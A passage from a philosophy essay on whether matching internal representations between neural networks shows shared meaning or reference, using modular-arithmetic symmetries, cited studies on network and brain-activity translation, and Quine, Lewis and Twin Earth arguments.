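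Quine would also have rejected matched embeddings as evidence, because they aren't behaviour. Lewis had no reason to exclude them, but even for him they would be evidence of what a passage is about, not of what the model believes. If two models' embeddings of "Mr Hall has measles" match, that doesn't show that either model believes he has measles.

### Structures that match in more than one way

In the table, C's coded word "measles" must mean "broken leg", but its "rubella" could mean either of A's diseases, because both are 5 away from "broken leg". Adding the word "pregnancy" might settle which one it means. Rubella is especially dangerous to unborn babies, so "pregnancy" should be closer to A's "rubella" than to its "measles", and C's coded word for pregnancy should be closer to whichever of its two candidates means "rubella".

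In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) studied this problem in small networks that learned arithmetic in two artificial languages with no symbols in common. The arithmetic wrapped around like the hours on a clock, so with 113 numbers, 0 comes after 112.

Addition on a clock with five numbers shows the difficulty. There, 1 + 3 = 4. If we double every number, going round the clock when necessary, 1 becomes 2, 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 3. The sum turns into 2 + 1 = 3, which is also true, and every other true sum stays true in the same way. An interpreter who had only the sums could not tell which symbol meant 1 and which meant 2.

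With 113 numbers, we can multiply everything by any number from 1 to 112. We can also add a fixed amount to the numbers on the left of each sum if we add twice as much to the answer. In symbols, *x* becomes *kx* + *d* on the left and *kx* + 2*d* on the right, because (*ka* + *d*) + (*kb* + *d*) = *k*(*a* + *b*) + 2*d*. The 112 choices for *k* and 113 for *d* give 12,656 schemes that keep every sum true. Only one of them is the intended translation, and learning more sums would not eliminate any of the others.

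Riemenschneider and Frank found the same ambiguity inside the trained networks. A network trained only on addition represented the answers in both languages using nearly the same group of directions in its activation space, but it put matching numbers in different places. On a scale where 1 means that two representations point in the same direction, matching numbers averaged 0.015. When networks also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, the average rose to 0.843. Only the intended translation preserves order. On the small clock, the larger of 1 and 3 is 3, but doubling turns this into the false claim that the larger of 2 and 1 is 1.

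Ordinary language involves far more relations than addition does, so exact ambiguities of this kind are probably rare in it. Approximate ones may be more common, because real networks match only roughly. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method for translating between records of different people's brain activity without training on paired records. The method first groups each person's responses to images, then matches groups between people by how similar each person's groups are to one another. Different starting groups lead to different translations, so the researchers produce several and keep the ones that are most consistent with one another. For example, translating Ann's brain activity into Ben's and then into Carl's should give the same result as translating Ann's directly into Carl's.

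Checking whether translations fit together is a sensible test, but wrong translations can pass it. Suppose A, B and C all use ordinary English, and an interpreter swaps "measles" and "rubella" when she translates A into B or C, but not when she translates B into C. Translating A into C directly gives the same result as going through B, so her three manuals fit together even though both manuals for A are wrong.

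### From matched structure to matched reference

Even the right match between two models may reflect only the text they were trained on. If both were trained on the same novels about an invented disease, their representations of it might match closely, but there would be no disease for them to refer to. The comparisons with vision models are more informative because a model trained only on pictures hasn't learned from text. If it groups pictures as a language model groups their captions, a likely reason is that both reflect the things in the pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation has limits. It is hard to see what picture would correspond to "I believe in the freedom of speech".

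If externalism is right, two networks can also match perfectly and refer to different things. This would happen with two models trained on the same sentences about "water", one on text from Earth and the other on text from Twin Earth. Networks that differ can likewise refer to the same thing. Homer knew nothing about hydrogen, so his beliefs about water formed a different pattern from a chemist's, but both were thinking about the same liquid.

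Matching structures rules out some bad translations, such as pairing A's "measles" with B's "mumps" when their places in the two networks are quite different. But it does not answer the permutation argument, because shifting what the words refer to in both models leaves every distance and correlation unchanged. Learning about order helped with the artificial languages only because the researchers held the meaning of "larger" fixed, and a permutation changes the interpretation of that word too.

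If an interpreter already knows that model A's "measles" refers to measles, a close match with model B's "measles" is evidence that B's does too, especially if both models learned the word from people who use it for that disease. To learn what A's word refers to in the same way, she would have to compare A with another speaker whose words she already understands.
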